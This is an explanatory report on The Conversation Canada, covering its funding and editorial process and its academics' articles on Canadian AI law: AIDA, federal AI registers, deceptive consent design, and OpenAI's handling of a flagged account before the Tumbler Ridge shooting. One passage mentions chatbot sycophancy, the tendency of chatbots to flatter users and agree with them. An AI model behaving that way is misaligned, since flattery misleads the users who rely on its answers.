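# The Conversation Canada and Its Coverage of AI Governance by Academics

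## How The Conversation Canada works, and the AI laws it has written about

The Conversation Canada is a non-profit news site whose articles are written by academics and edited by journalists. It is the Canadian edition of The Conversation, a network that began in Australia in 2011 and now has editions in Britain, the United States, France, Africa and elsewhere. Other outlets may reprint its articles for free if they credit the author and don't change the text. Along with politics, health and the environment, the site has covered how Canada should govern artificial intelligence. The federal government proposed an AI law in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025 and the government turned to other measures. How far readers can rely on an article about AI governance depends partly on how it reached the site and partly on what the law was when it was published.

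### Founders, money and staff

Alfred Hermida and Mary Lynn Young, two former journalists who taught journalism at the University of British Columbia (UBC), founded the Canadian edition. In an essay for its first day of publication, they complained that much scholarly knowledge is in expensive journals and written for other scholars, and that a few companies own much of the Canadian press. They wanted journalists to edit and curate the work of academics, and the results to circulate as widely as possible.

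The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding agency, gave the founders $50,000 in July 2015 for a feasibility study and another $200,000 the following year, according to University Affairs' *The Conversation website, written by academics, comes to Canada*. Hermida described the larger grant as seed capital. By the launch on 26 June 2017, the pair had persuaded 17 universities to pay annual fees on a sliding scale for at least three years. A family foundation had also contributed, and The Canadian Press, the national news agency, had agreed to carry the site's articles on its wire.

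The first editor, Scott White, came from that same agency. He had been its editor-in-chief for 16 years before moving to the newspaper chain Postmedia in 2014, according to *Former CP editor-in-chief Scott White named editor of The Conversation Canada* (Watson, 2017). White began with five commissioning editors, who worked from the University of Toronto and UBC. More than 500 scholars had already signed up as contributors, according to The Conversation's launch notice. A year later, the site had published over 800 articles and was about to open a French-language edition, La Conversation Canada, according to *A year in, The Conversation Canada makes its mark* (University Affairs, 2018). That edition appeared in 2018. On its fifth anniversary, The Conversation Canada (2022) reported that it had 11 full-time editors. Kim Honey has since become editor-in-chief and chief executive. In *A letter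 from Kim Honey, The Conversation Canada’s new editor-in-chief and CEO*, she promised to keep countering misinformation and to strengthen the partnerships with member universities.

The number of member universities has grown well beyond the original 17. The Conversation's *Founding Members* page lists 14 founding universities, including Toronto, UBC, Alberta and Waterloo, and 31 other members, including McGill, Ottawa, York and the Université de Montréal. Nearly every large research university in Canada is a member. The Conversation Canada tells its donors that its legal owner is a registered charity called the Academic Journalism Society.

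The Conversation Canada, which publishes articles on federal AI policy, still gets some of its money from the federal government. Canadian Heritage's *Grants and Contributions* records a grant of $140,939 for 2024–25 from the Canada Periodical Fund, which supports magazines and non-daily newspapers, and two federal research councils are also among the site's funders. The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require funders to accept that editors decide what to publish on merit, and require the outlet to disclose where its money comes from. These rules don't prove that the outlet is independent, but the periodical grant lets recipients spend the money where they need it most, and its stated purpose doesn't concern what they publish.

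Member institutions get detailed reader statistics in return for their fees. Hermida told University Affairs at the launch that universities and grant committees were looking for ways to see the impact of research. Universities therefore have a reason to want their scholars widely read, but no obvious reason to prefer one view of AI law to another.

### From pitch to publication

A law professor who wants to write about a new AI bill registers as an author and explains in a short form what she would argue, why it matters now and why she is the person to argue it. In its guide for contributors, The Conversation Canada (2025) promises to answer within a week. It asks her to wait for that answer before filing an article, because editors often receive several pitches on one topic. An editor who accepts the pitch sends her a brief with a deadline and a word count. For articles about a scheduled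 event such as a federal election, The Conversation asks for the pitch at least five business days ahead.

The idea can also come from the newsroom. UBC's *Writing for The Conversation Canada* explains that editors regularly email registered academics to find someone who can write on a topic in the news. The psychologist Penny Pexman told The Gauntlet (2022), a student newspaper, that she answered an editor's request for an article on the word game Wordle because she had studied Scrabble and thought that might be relevant. The site's rules allow authors to write only about their own areas of expertise, but her example suggests that research on a related subject can be enough. Readers have more reason to check what an author has studied when the article is about AI law than when it is about word games, since a specialist in privacy law, for example, may not know much about how AI systems fail.

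McMaster University's *Writing for The Conversation Canada* gives the ideal article length as 750 to 800 words, which leaves little room to explain a bill that contains three separate acts. The Conversation Canada looks for analysis of current news, accounts of new research and explainers that will stay relevant. The author and editor work on the text together in a shared online system. The editor, a staff journalist, finds the newsworthy point and makes it clear to people outside the field. Staff check the facts, and then the lead author must approve the final version, including the headline, pictures and captions, before it is published. The editor-in-chief makes the final decision on whether to publish.

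Authors receive no fee, and University Affairs described their articles as a community service. Each author gets a private dashboard that shows how many people have read the article and who has reprinted it.

An article's lead author must be a current academic or researcher at a university. PhD candidates qualify, and master's students may write with a professor as co-author. The Canadian edition turns away undergraduates, professors at colleges and at CEGEPs (Quebec's colleges between high school and university), and staff of think tanks or non-profit research groups who hold no university post. Many people who work on AI policy full time, and most of the engineers who build AI systems, hold no university post, so their views can appear on the site only when an academic cites them.

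The guidelines require authors to disclose any funding or affiliation that bears on their subject, or that readers might think does, such as research funding, political ties or shares in a relevant company. The declaration appears beside the article, and an author who hides something may lose the right to contribute. A conflict does not usually stop publication, because disclosure is mainly meant to inform readers. UBC's page adds a newer requirement that authors tell the editors if they used AI to prepare an article and explain how.

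This process is not peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to other specialists who look for errors of method or reasoning and can recommend rejection. The network's guidelines provide for staff to check facts, but not for a second scholar in the field to read the article before it runs. An editor can catch a wrong date or a misquoted clause and can ask for a source, but the network relies mostly on the author to judge whether a legal argument is sound or a survey supports the conclusion drawn from it. Many articles summarise research that has passed peer review elsewhere, though the policy advice an author adds may not have been reviewed.

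At the launch, White told University Affairs that the site would offer "objective information, not opinion", so that readers could make up their own minds. He thought other Canadian media wanted to do the same but lacked the resources. Taken literally, his promise does not match the site's guidelines, which describe the views in articles as "the personal opinions of the experts named" and say that many articles will take a position on a disputed topic, possibly to the exclusion of other ideas. Even Young and Hermida spoke of analysis and commentary on launch day. A fairer reading is that White was promising evidence-backed opinion from people who know the subject, which the guidelines do call for. Authors may argue a side but may not leave out relevant facts because they are inconvenient.

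The Conversation Canada aims for balance over time, across all its articles on a subject, and its editors must seek out and commission serious alternative views. It does not generally publish an article that only rebuts an earlier one. The critic must be an academic and offer an analysis with its own evidence. The subjects of an article do not always get a chance to respond before publication. The guidelines usually require no right of reply when an academic analyses matters on the public record, which would cover most criticism of a published bill, but the duty to seek a response grows with the seriousness of an allegation. A single article on AI law is therefore likely to present one informed person's case, and the opposing case may not have been published yet.

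### The law behind the articles

On 16 June 2022, the federal government introduced Bill C-27 in the House of Commons. *Five things to know about Bill C-27*, which Arai wrote for the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, describes the bill's three proposed acts. The first would have replaced the privacy provisions of the roughly 20-year-old federal law on personal information in the private sector. The second would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Versions of both had appeared in a 2020 bill that died when the 2021 election was called. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new and was Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law.

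AIDA placed its duties on anyone "responsible" for an AI system. That meant any person, company, partnership or other legal entity that designed or developed a system, made it available for use, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. If a firm built loan-screening software and sold it across the country, and a bank ran it, both could have been responsible for the same system.

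Each responsible party would have had to assess whether the system was "high-impact". If so, they would have had to take measures against its risks, monitor whether those measures worked, keep records, and publish a plain-language description of the system on a public website. Other rules would have covered making data anonymous. A minister with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach could have ordered the company to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor.

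The bill as introduced defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which the government had not yet written. Much of the detail on how to comply was also left to future regulations. Arai noted that AIDA resembled the European Union's AI Act in sorting systems by risk but was far less prescriptive. In the loan example, neither the software firm nor the bank could have learned from the bill whether the heavier duties applied to them. Scholars emphasized this gap, among other objections.

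In September 2023, while C-27 was still before Parliament, the government issued a voluntary code of conduct as a quicker measure. It covers companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content on request. Signatories commit to measures on matters including safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The code has no legal force, so companies can decline to sign it, and those that sign but fall short face no penalty under it.

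Bill C-27 never became law because Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Prorogation formally ends a session of Parliament and cancels government bills that have not passed. The law professor Ignacio Cofone noted in Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, that the government has since said AIDA will not return as drafted. After the prorogation, authors who found fault with AIDA could no longer hope that Parliament would amend it. The old privacy law stayed in place, and authors had to argue either from the laws that remained or for a new one.

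On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the government's national strategy, AI for All, which is mainly about increasing adoption. The Prime Minister's Office set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and projected $200 billion in additional growth. The strategy treats safety largely as a condition of adoption, on the reasoning that people will not use a technology they distrust. In its chapter on protecting Canadians, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises a new consumer privacy law and new online safety laws. It also sets aside $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies AI risks and evaluates models, and announces a certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. These measures do not include a general AI law of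 the kind AIDA would have been.

The omission was deliberate. On the day of the launch, law professor Michael Geist wrote in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation, and recalled that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, thought the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. Geist did not regret the loss of a European-style act, which he thought had failed to catch on worldwide and had proved hard to implement even in Europe. But he could not understand the lack of firm transparency rules, such as a requirement that companies disclose which works they used to train their models. He also doubted that privacy and online safety laws could deal with automated hiring decisions or police use of AI.

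Cofone was harsher. He pointed out that the certificate is voluntary, so it requires nothing of products that don't carry it, and that the Safety Institute can evaluate a model but cannot stop a company from deploying it. He thought the strategy was designed to make people feel safe enough to use AI rather than to protect them. The two professors disagree about whether Canada needed something like AIDA, but neither thinks the strategy fills the gap AIDA left.

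The promised bills soon followed, including Bill C-34, on digital safety, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. Ridder (2026) reported for The Canadian Press, in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, that it would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Before the bill appeared, Geist had said that such a duty could work well because it is flexible, but he worried that the government might add age checks that would force everyone to show identification before using a chatbot. Of the two advocates in Ridder's report, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on details still to come, much as AIDA's would have. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the bill to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

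Bill C-36 takes up privacy, the part of C-27 that did not directly concern AI. According to Cofone, it would require companies to tell customers when an automated system had made a decision about them, such as whether to approve a loan, and would let customers ask which data the system had used. It would also give a new regulator power over surveillance pricing, in which a company works out how much a customer is willing to pay and charges her more. Cofone objects that companies can do this without her personal data, by finding patterns in many other people's records and inferring what someone like her will pay. A rule built around her own information can therefore miss the harm. The bill would also put no limit on what automated systems may decide, even though companies would have to disclose the decisions.

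C-34 and C-36 were still proposals when Ridder and Cofone described them. A federal bill becomes law only after the House of Commons and the Senate pass it and it receives royal assent. C-27 spent two and a half years in Parliament without becoming law.

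## Articles based on the authors' own research: the case against AIDA

The Conversation Canada published at least two articles about Bill C-27 while it was before Parliament. One is about AIDA, and the other is about the privacy law in the same bill. In both, academics used their own research to judge the government's proposals. Both articles appear on The Conversation's topic page for the bill, in a copy dated 30 April 2024. There may have been more, since the bill remained before Parliament for another eight months and editors could have filed an article on AIDA under a broader topic.

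Joanna Redden, who teaches media studies at Western University, and Fenwick McKelvey, who works on technology policy at Concordia University, published *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* in The Conversation on 11 April 2024. They were promoting two new pieces of research: the Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) register, a list of AI and automated systems in Canadian government agencies, and a report on a decade of Canadian AI policy. They argued that governments already use AI widely, that AIDA would not apply to this use, and that Ottawa had never properly consulted the public. They wanted Parliament to split AIDA from Bill C-27 and send it back for consultation and redrafting. One subheading, "Withdrawal of AIDA", is a little stronger than the text under it.

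### The 303 entries

The TAG register took Redden two years. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) names four colleagues who developed it with her at the Starling Centre: Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann. The Public Law Project, a British group, also collaborated. They had no full official list to start from. *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, a Canadian Press story published by CTV News, reports that Redden compiled the register from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests.

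The day before the article appeared, the register had 303 entries. Federal agencies accounted for 95 per cent of them, or about 288. An entry shows that a public body used or tried an automated tool at some point. Redden told The Canadian Press that the available information often doesn't show when or why an agency introduced a system, whether it still uses it, what data goes in or whether anything has gone wrong. The Department of National Defence had ended an experiment with AI in hiring in March 2021, and the Public Health Agency had dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide. The number of systems running in April 2024 could therefore have been lower than 303, because some projects had ended, or higher, because agencies disclose so little.

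The stakes also vary widely from one entry to the next. Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses AI to find marine mammals in aerial and satellite images. The immigration department uses it to sort temporary visa applications and determine that some applicants are eligible, although a spokesperson said that its automated systems cannot reject anyone or recommend a rejection. Redden argued that "the sheer number of applications" showed what a problem AIDA's exemption for government was. The visa tools support her case better than the total number of entries does, because a mistake in processing a visa can affect someone's life, while the total includes tools like the marine mammal detector, which people don't need a new law to protect them from.

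Redden and McKelvey also pointed out that the government had published only 18 algorithmic impact assessments, which a 2019 federal directive requires for automated systems that help make administrative decisions. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that scores a project from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Having 18 assessments for 303 entries looks like widespread non-compliance. When The Canadian Press asked about the gap, a spokesperson for the Treasury Board, which oversees the directive, said that it covers uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many federal applications have none.

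That is a fair answer for the marine mammals, but neither it nor the TAG register shows how many of the other systems should have had an assessment. The figure of 18 is good evidence that the public had little to read about government AI, but weak evidence that departments were breaking the rules.

### The government's own register

Nineteen months after the article, the federal government published its own list of AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced over 400 systems at 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete dataset in *Bureaucratic Silences* and counted 409.

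The difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth, because the federal register excludes provincial and municipal systems, as well as AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Nobody can say how many systems are in both lists without matching the entries one by one. The federal figure still supports Redden's sense of the scale, since the government itself counts hundreds of systems.

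The way officials built their register supports Redden even more. They drew on impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records (Government of Canada, 2025), much the same materials she had used from outside government. Unlike Redden, officials could then ask departments to verify the data (Government of Canada, *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*). But the government would hardly have needed to begin with old information requests if it had been keeping good track of its AI.

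Das and colleagues' results also partly support the Treasury Board's spokesperson. Eighty-six per cent of the systems are for internal use, and only 21.4 per cent use personal information, though about a quarter of the entries don't specify their data practices. Internal tools can still affect people outside government. One system highlights "essential details" for the officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The federal list is also far from complete, since it includes only 42 institutions and the government has more than 200 departments and agencies.

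Redden and McKelvey had asked for an independent, adequately funded public authority to maintain a register of government and business uses of AI, and they cited advocates who want audit results and details of the variables each system relies on. The Treasury Board Secretariat is not independent of the government whose AI it catalogues, and its register doesn't cover business. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa called the decision to create the register an important commitment but wanted it to include links to impact assessments and information on human oversight and performance. Das and colleagues, who studied the register's entries rather than the systems in operation, were more critical. They concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can learn that a system exists but get little that would help them challenge it.

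The government has promised to improve the register. Its open-government plan calls for information on how models were trained and how departments look for bias, and the Treasury Board Secretariat consulted the public between January and March 2026. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that the draft was on schedule. They present the register as part of a strategy for AI in the public service, and there is no sign that the article prompted it.

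### Consultation, money and the comparison abroad

Redden and McKelvey based their complaint about consultation on the other piece of research. In *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, McKelvey (2024) announced a report that he and Sophie Toupin had coordinated as part of a project comparing Canada, Germany, Britain and France. The report found that Canadian AI policy had focused on economic and industrial goals and neglected Indigenous rights, the creative sector and the environment. It also found that governments lacked clear mandates to consult people and effective ways to use what they heard.

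The report covers 2011 to 2022, and the government introduced AIDA in June 2022, so the report can show the habits that produced the bill but not how the government handled it afterwards. Other researchers had made the complaint about AIDA itself. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) objected that the act had arrived without public notice and called for a formal consultation. The House of Commons industry committee did later hear witnesses, including the law professors Jennifer Quaid and Céline Castets-Renard, as the transcript at openparliament.ca shows. But a committee chooses its witnesses, and it hears them after the bill has been written. The authors' claim that there was no "meaningful" consultation holds up reasonably well, as long as nobody reads it as a claim that the government listened to no one.

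Their figure on spending is harder to check. The prime minister announced $2.4 billion for AI on 7 April 2024, and they wrote that only four per cent of it, or about $96 million, would go to AI's social impacts. They mentioned existential risks, help for workers who might lose their jobs, and a future AI and data commissioner, but gave no amounts and didn't show how they calculated the percentage. It would change with a different view of what counts as a social impact. They also suggested that the government's approach has made Canadians trust AI less. Trust may well be low, but they gave no evidence in the article that policy caused it.

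The authors based their claim that Canada had fallen behind on comparisons with other jurisdictions, not on their own data. They cited the European Union's AI Act and a White House executive order, both of which apply to government uses of AI. The European act came into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Even before then, the order was an awkward comparison with AIDA because a president uses executive orders to instruct his own agencies. The closest Canadian equivalent was the 2019 directive. The United States still has one measure that Redden and McKelvey wanted. According to Scassa, a separate order requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

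The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* (2026) still supports the broader point. It compares Canada with the United States, China and the EU, and finds Canada "clearly lagging" all three in AI governance.

### Amend the bill or start again?

The government defended AIDA mainly as flexible, calling its reliance on future regulations "agile" because officials could respond as the technology changed. *Canada sits on the fence in regulating AI*, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine CBA National, reports that defence and calls AIDA "an empty bucket of a law". In a speech to Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, the Liberal MP Chandra Arya defended Bill C-27 as a whole, promising guardrails for AI, stronger privacy and room for innovation. Neither defence answers the objection about government use, because regulations that could define a "high-impact" system still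 could not have brought in departments the act exempted.

Parliament could have fixed that by amending the bill. *Planned Obsolescence*, by CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, proposed extending AIDA to the public sector, defining "high-impact" in the act and creating an independent regulator. A reader can accept everything Redden and McKelvey say about the 303 entries and still prefer amending the bill. Their demand to start again depends on the complaint about consultation, because an amendment can't replace a public debate that should have happened before the bill was drafted.

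Others had reached the same conclusion earlier. The signatories of an open letter considered AIDA "directionally sound" and wanted it to move forward before the summer. Geist (2023) replied in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill* that the House had at most 43 sitting days left, far too few to examine all of Bill C-27. In Canadian Lawyer's *Critics say Artificial Intelligence and Data Act needs to focus more*, law professor Kristen Thomasen gave a reason for getting the law right at the start: "It's difficult to change laws after they are passed." Critics also had complaints that Redden and McKelvey barely touched. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* that advocates and academics thought the act neglected collective harms (harms to groups rather than individuals) and that its enforcement was too weak.

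More consultation would not necessarily have produced the tougher law these critics wanted, because it would also have had to include critics who thought the government's proposed amendments went too far. Sookman (2024), a lawyer writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, argued that the new list of high-impact systems was too broad. He also objected that officials would both write the rules and enforce them with fines and shutdown orders, with no right of appeal.

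The weakest part of Redden and McKelvey's case is that they don't say what should have governed companies' use of AI during the redrafting. A new bill might have taken years. In the end Canada got neither the amended act nor a new one, and Future of Good's *A race to regulate* reports that some experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass in any case. After the bill died, a law firm's post-mortem, Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, again objected to the government exemption. It argues that because "the government has guns", any future AI law should cover the public sector.

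### Deceptive design and consent

The other article on the topic page, *Consumer Privacy Protection Act could lead to fines for deceptive designs*, is by Jonathan Obar, who teaches communication at York University in Toronto. It examines a ban in the privacy part of Bill C-27 on obtaining people's consent online by deceptive or misleading means. Obar's main example is the clickwrap, the sign-up screen with a bright "accept" button and small links to the terms of service and privacy policy.

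Two of his own studies support the argument. In one, participants said that they saw the button first and that the links were "easy to miss". The other, which he says had not yet passed peer review, suggests that the buttons are rarely labelled "agree" and often labelled with phrases such as "sign up" or "create account", so people may not notice that they are consenting. He connects this to AI through training data. Some developers never deal with the people whose data they use, so it is unclear who must ensure that those people gave lawful consent.

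Obar argued that a ban changes little unless a government enforces it. France's data protection authority fined Google the equivalent of C$215 million and Facebook C$86 million in 2022, because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Action by the US Federal Trade Commission led the phone company Vonage to refund the equivalent of C$133 million to customers who had found it easy to sign up and very hard to cancel. Obar thought Canada's ban might move companies away from clickwraps if Ottawa followed these examples, but wrote that it was "difficult to tell".

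Obar was right to be cautious, since neither penalty was for a clickwrap. A regulator can show fairly easily that refusing takes more clicks than accepting. To punish a clickwrap, it would have to prove that a prominent button and a small link amount to deception, and Obar's studies show only that people overlook the link. He disclosed that the Privacy Commissioner's office had funded some of the work, which matters because Bill C-27 would have given that office a part in enforcing the ban.

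In late 2024 the office published a report on deceptive designs in 145 websites and apps, according to Gowling WLG's *Deceptive design patterns in Canada*. The proposed ban died with the bill soon afterwards.

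## Articles that argue from events and existing law: chatbots, safeguards and AI risk

Redden, McKelvey and Obar used data they had collected themselves to evaluate Bill C-27. Other authors have started from an event in the news and asked how the law dealt with it. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, an assistant professor of health ethics at Simon Fraser University, did this twice after the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. He could publish within two weeks because he relied mostly on news reports and existing law, but OpenAI, the company at the centre of the case, had not yet given its full account.

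### The warning before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then died of a self-inflicted wound. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence scenarios. Roughly a dozen employees knew about the account and some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

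On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. Staff had considered referring the case to the police in June 2025, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

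### The first article

On 24 February, Bélisle-Pipon argued in *Danger was flagged, but not reported* that the case went beyond one company's misjudgment. No Canadian law settled who is responsible when an AI company has information that could prevent violence, so OpenAI had only its own policy to follow. He wrote that the ban addressed the company's liability but left someone with violent thoughts cut off from any help.

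He compared chatbots with therapy because people tell them their fears and violent fantasies in private and get a warm response. Under the Tarasoff principle, named after a 1970s California case, a therapist must give warning if a patient poses a credible threat to an identifiable person. OpenAI's staff faced much the same decision, but he wrote that they were software engineers and content moderators without a clinician's training in telling a fantasy from an intention.

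The comparison clarifies the problem, but Bélisle-Pipon overstated the law when he wrote that Canadian provinces have adopted this duty through mental health legislation. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality to protect the public, but did not rule that he had to. Provincial health privacy laws generally permit such a warning without requiring it. A law that forced AI companies to report users would therefore go further than the rule many Canadian therapists work under.

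He also blamed the loss of two bills, AIDA and the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. He was right that Canada had no rule for this situation, but the two bills probably would not have created one. AIDA's duties concerned the risks of AI systems, not reports to the police about their users. C-63 was mainly about social media, and Bélisle-Pipon himself insists that chatbots are fundamentally different.

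Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Bélisle-Pipon thought this exception was too vague for the uncertain signals in a chatbot conversation, and that a foreign company in doubt would do nothing. Two days later, O'Leary instead attributed OpenAI's failure to report the account to the company's own threshold. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. The privacy law hadn't changed in the meantime, so it probably hadn't stopped the company from reporting the account.

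The article ends with three proposals:

- a law with clear thresholds for when AI companies must refer conversations to the authorities, written with mental health professionals, police and privacy experts;
- an independent digital safety commission, whose trained staff would assess worrying cases so that neither the company nor an armed police unit had to respond first;
- a privacy law that states plainly when an AI company may disclose what a user wrote.

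### OpenAI's pledges and the second article

O'Leary promised the government a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and more work on the referral criteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then met Solomon and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. Altman agreed to report threats directly to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, to review accounts the company had flagged earlier, and to give Canadian experts access to its safety office.

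Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation*, rejected this as a solution on 18 March. He argued that OpenAI would report users more readily but would still decide alone which ones to report. Human review of flagged accounts did not reassure him, because people had reviewed the account in this case and had followed a company policy that no outsider could see or challenge.

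He objected mainly that the pledges regulate users, not AI systems. He called this "the surveillance substitution," meaning that a company's monitoring of its customers takes the place of the AI law a country lacks. Research, including his own, suggests that people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private. If they expect a call from the police, the most vulnerable may stop talking about their distress. He acknowledged that nobody has studied whether this happens.

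He again called for Parliament to set thresholds and for an independent body to assess cases. He also called for "model-level accountability", meaning rules for the chatbots themselves, which he had not done before. A regulator would ask how a model is designed to respond when a user's talk of violence escalates, and what tests and audits the company must carry out.

Some of his criticism is too sweeping. He wrote that the arrangement with OpenAI does not address how its systems are built or how they respond. Yet O'Leary had written that the models should try to calm users in distress and had promised to direct them to local helplines, both of which concern how the systems respond. He also asked who had changed the referral thresholds and by what criteria, which O'Leary had already partly answered. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had advised the company, and a user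 no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral.

Bélisle-Pipon's question about outside review remains unanswered, because O'Leary offered to work with the government but gave it no power to check or enforce anything. The law clinic CIPPIC similarly argued for enforceable obligations because OpenAI had yet to provide a plan for meeting its goals. CIPPIC also noted reports of talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would be a voluntary version of the body Bélisle-Pipon wants.

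### Do the two articles fit together?

In February, Bélisle-Pipon called for a law requiring AI companies to report some users, and in March he objected to a channel from private conversations to the police. But in both articles, Parliament would set the threshold for reporting, and trained people outside the company would assess each case.

The two articles fit together less well on surveillance. A company can't refer a dangerous conversation unless it monitors conversations, whoever sets the threshold for referral. An assessment body might even increase the number of conversations that companies pass on, since it would review cases too uncertain for the police. A frightened user may not care much whether the rule came from OpenAI or from Parliament. The second article also drops the call for a clearer privacy law, which would have made disclosure easier. His scheme would still depend on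 surveillance, though it would make that surveillance more accountable and send police to fewer homes.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, was more worried about the duty to report itself. He pointed out that most AI regulation deals with what a system produces, such as dangerous medical advice. A duty to report would instead cover what users write, and he saw no obvious reason to limit it to chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's text messages, emails and stored documents. If the threshold for reporting were too low, innocent people could face police investigations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very low error rate would affect many people.

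Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their safety policies, including the standard for going to the police, and to report each year how many disclosures they make. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He thought it telling that Solomon had to meet with executives just to learn OpenAI's policy.

Transparency alone would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because OpenAI could have published its threshold, followed it and still not called the police. But Geist's proposal would give Parliament the figures it needs to set a sensible threshold, and Bélisle-Pipon doesn't explain how Parliament would choose one without them. The two writers are closer than their headlines suggest, since both distrust secret company standards and would accept public ones.

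Three months after the second article, the government introduced Bill C-34, its digital safety bill. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), by the law firm Osler, describes it as one of the first Canadian laws that would put direct safety duties on chatbot operators, including a duty to be transparent. That partly meets Geist's request and the call for rules on the systems themselves. But according to *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a post on the blog Freezenet, the bill leaves later regulations to settle when an AI company should contact the police. If so, officials would set the threshold that Bélisle-Pipon wanted Parliament to define.

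### Safeguards instead of a ban

On 19 November 2025, three months before the shooting, Simon Blanchette made a more general case for regulation in The Conversation's *We Can't Ban AI, but We Can Build the Guardrails* (2025). Blanchette lectures at McGill University's management faculty, which promoted the article in *Guardrails can help ensure safe, fair and transparent AI* (2025). He wanted Canada to adopt a phased law like the European Union's AI Act, with an immediate ban on the most dangerous uses and increasingly strict duties for others. He also wanted much more training for workers and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before releasing them.

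Blanchette opened with a Quebec man whom a court had fined $5,000 for defending himself with expert quotes and legal precedents that did not exist. The case is a memorable example of what can go wrong when people trust AI too much, but it is a weak argument for a new law because the court punished the man under existing rules. It better supports Blanchette's point about training. He reported that nearly half of employees who use AI at work have had no training in it, and that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized firms offer a formal program.

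His summary of the European act is useful to a reader who has never heard of it, but he says little about what compliance costs companies or how well the rules work. The act was too new to offer much evidence on either. The ban in his headline is also easy to argue against, since hardly anyone in the Canadian debate wanted to prohibit AI altogether.

The government's AI for All strategy later took up his advice on AI literacy, but it does not include the phased law he recommended. Literacy is a central element of the strategy, according to Education News Canada's *Beyond literacy, students need to be fluent with AI* (2026), and the strategy includes free training for Canadians.

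### The 2026 strategy and the case for coordination

The Conversation Canada probably also ran *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy has ambitious growth targets*, a June 2026 article whose full headline adds "falls short on workers and the environment". The outlet and author are unconfirmed, so the author's field can't yet be compared with the argument. A record of the coverage from PolyU, a Hong Kong university, includes a passage on women, who use AI less than men do. The passage cites a study in which people rated engineers nine per cent less competent if they believed the engineers had used AI, although the work was identical. The reduction was 13 per cent for women and six per cent for men.

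The article says the strategy addresses the problem through encouragement and training. The study gives a good reason to doubt that these will be enough, but it doesn't show that fear of this penalty is why women use AI less. One search of the Canadian edition found no articles about Bill C-34, and no search properly covered Bill C-36, so the edition may have published more on the bills.

All these authors wanted the government to do more. Readers have to look elsewhere for the opposite case, for example to *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, by Tyler Stevenson and Matthew da Mota, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Stevenson is an undergraduate at UBC and da Mota used to manage a CIGI program on global AI risks, so on those credentials neither could have published the article in The Conversation Canada.

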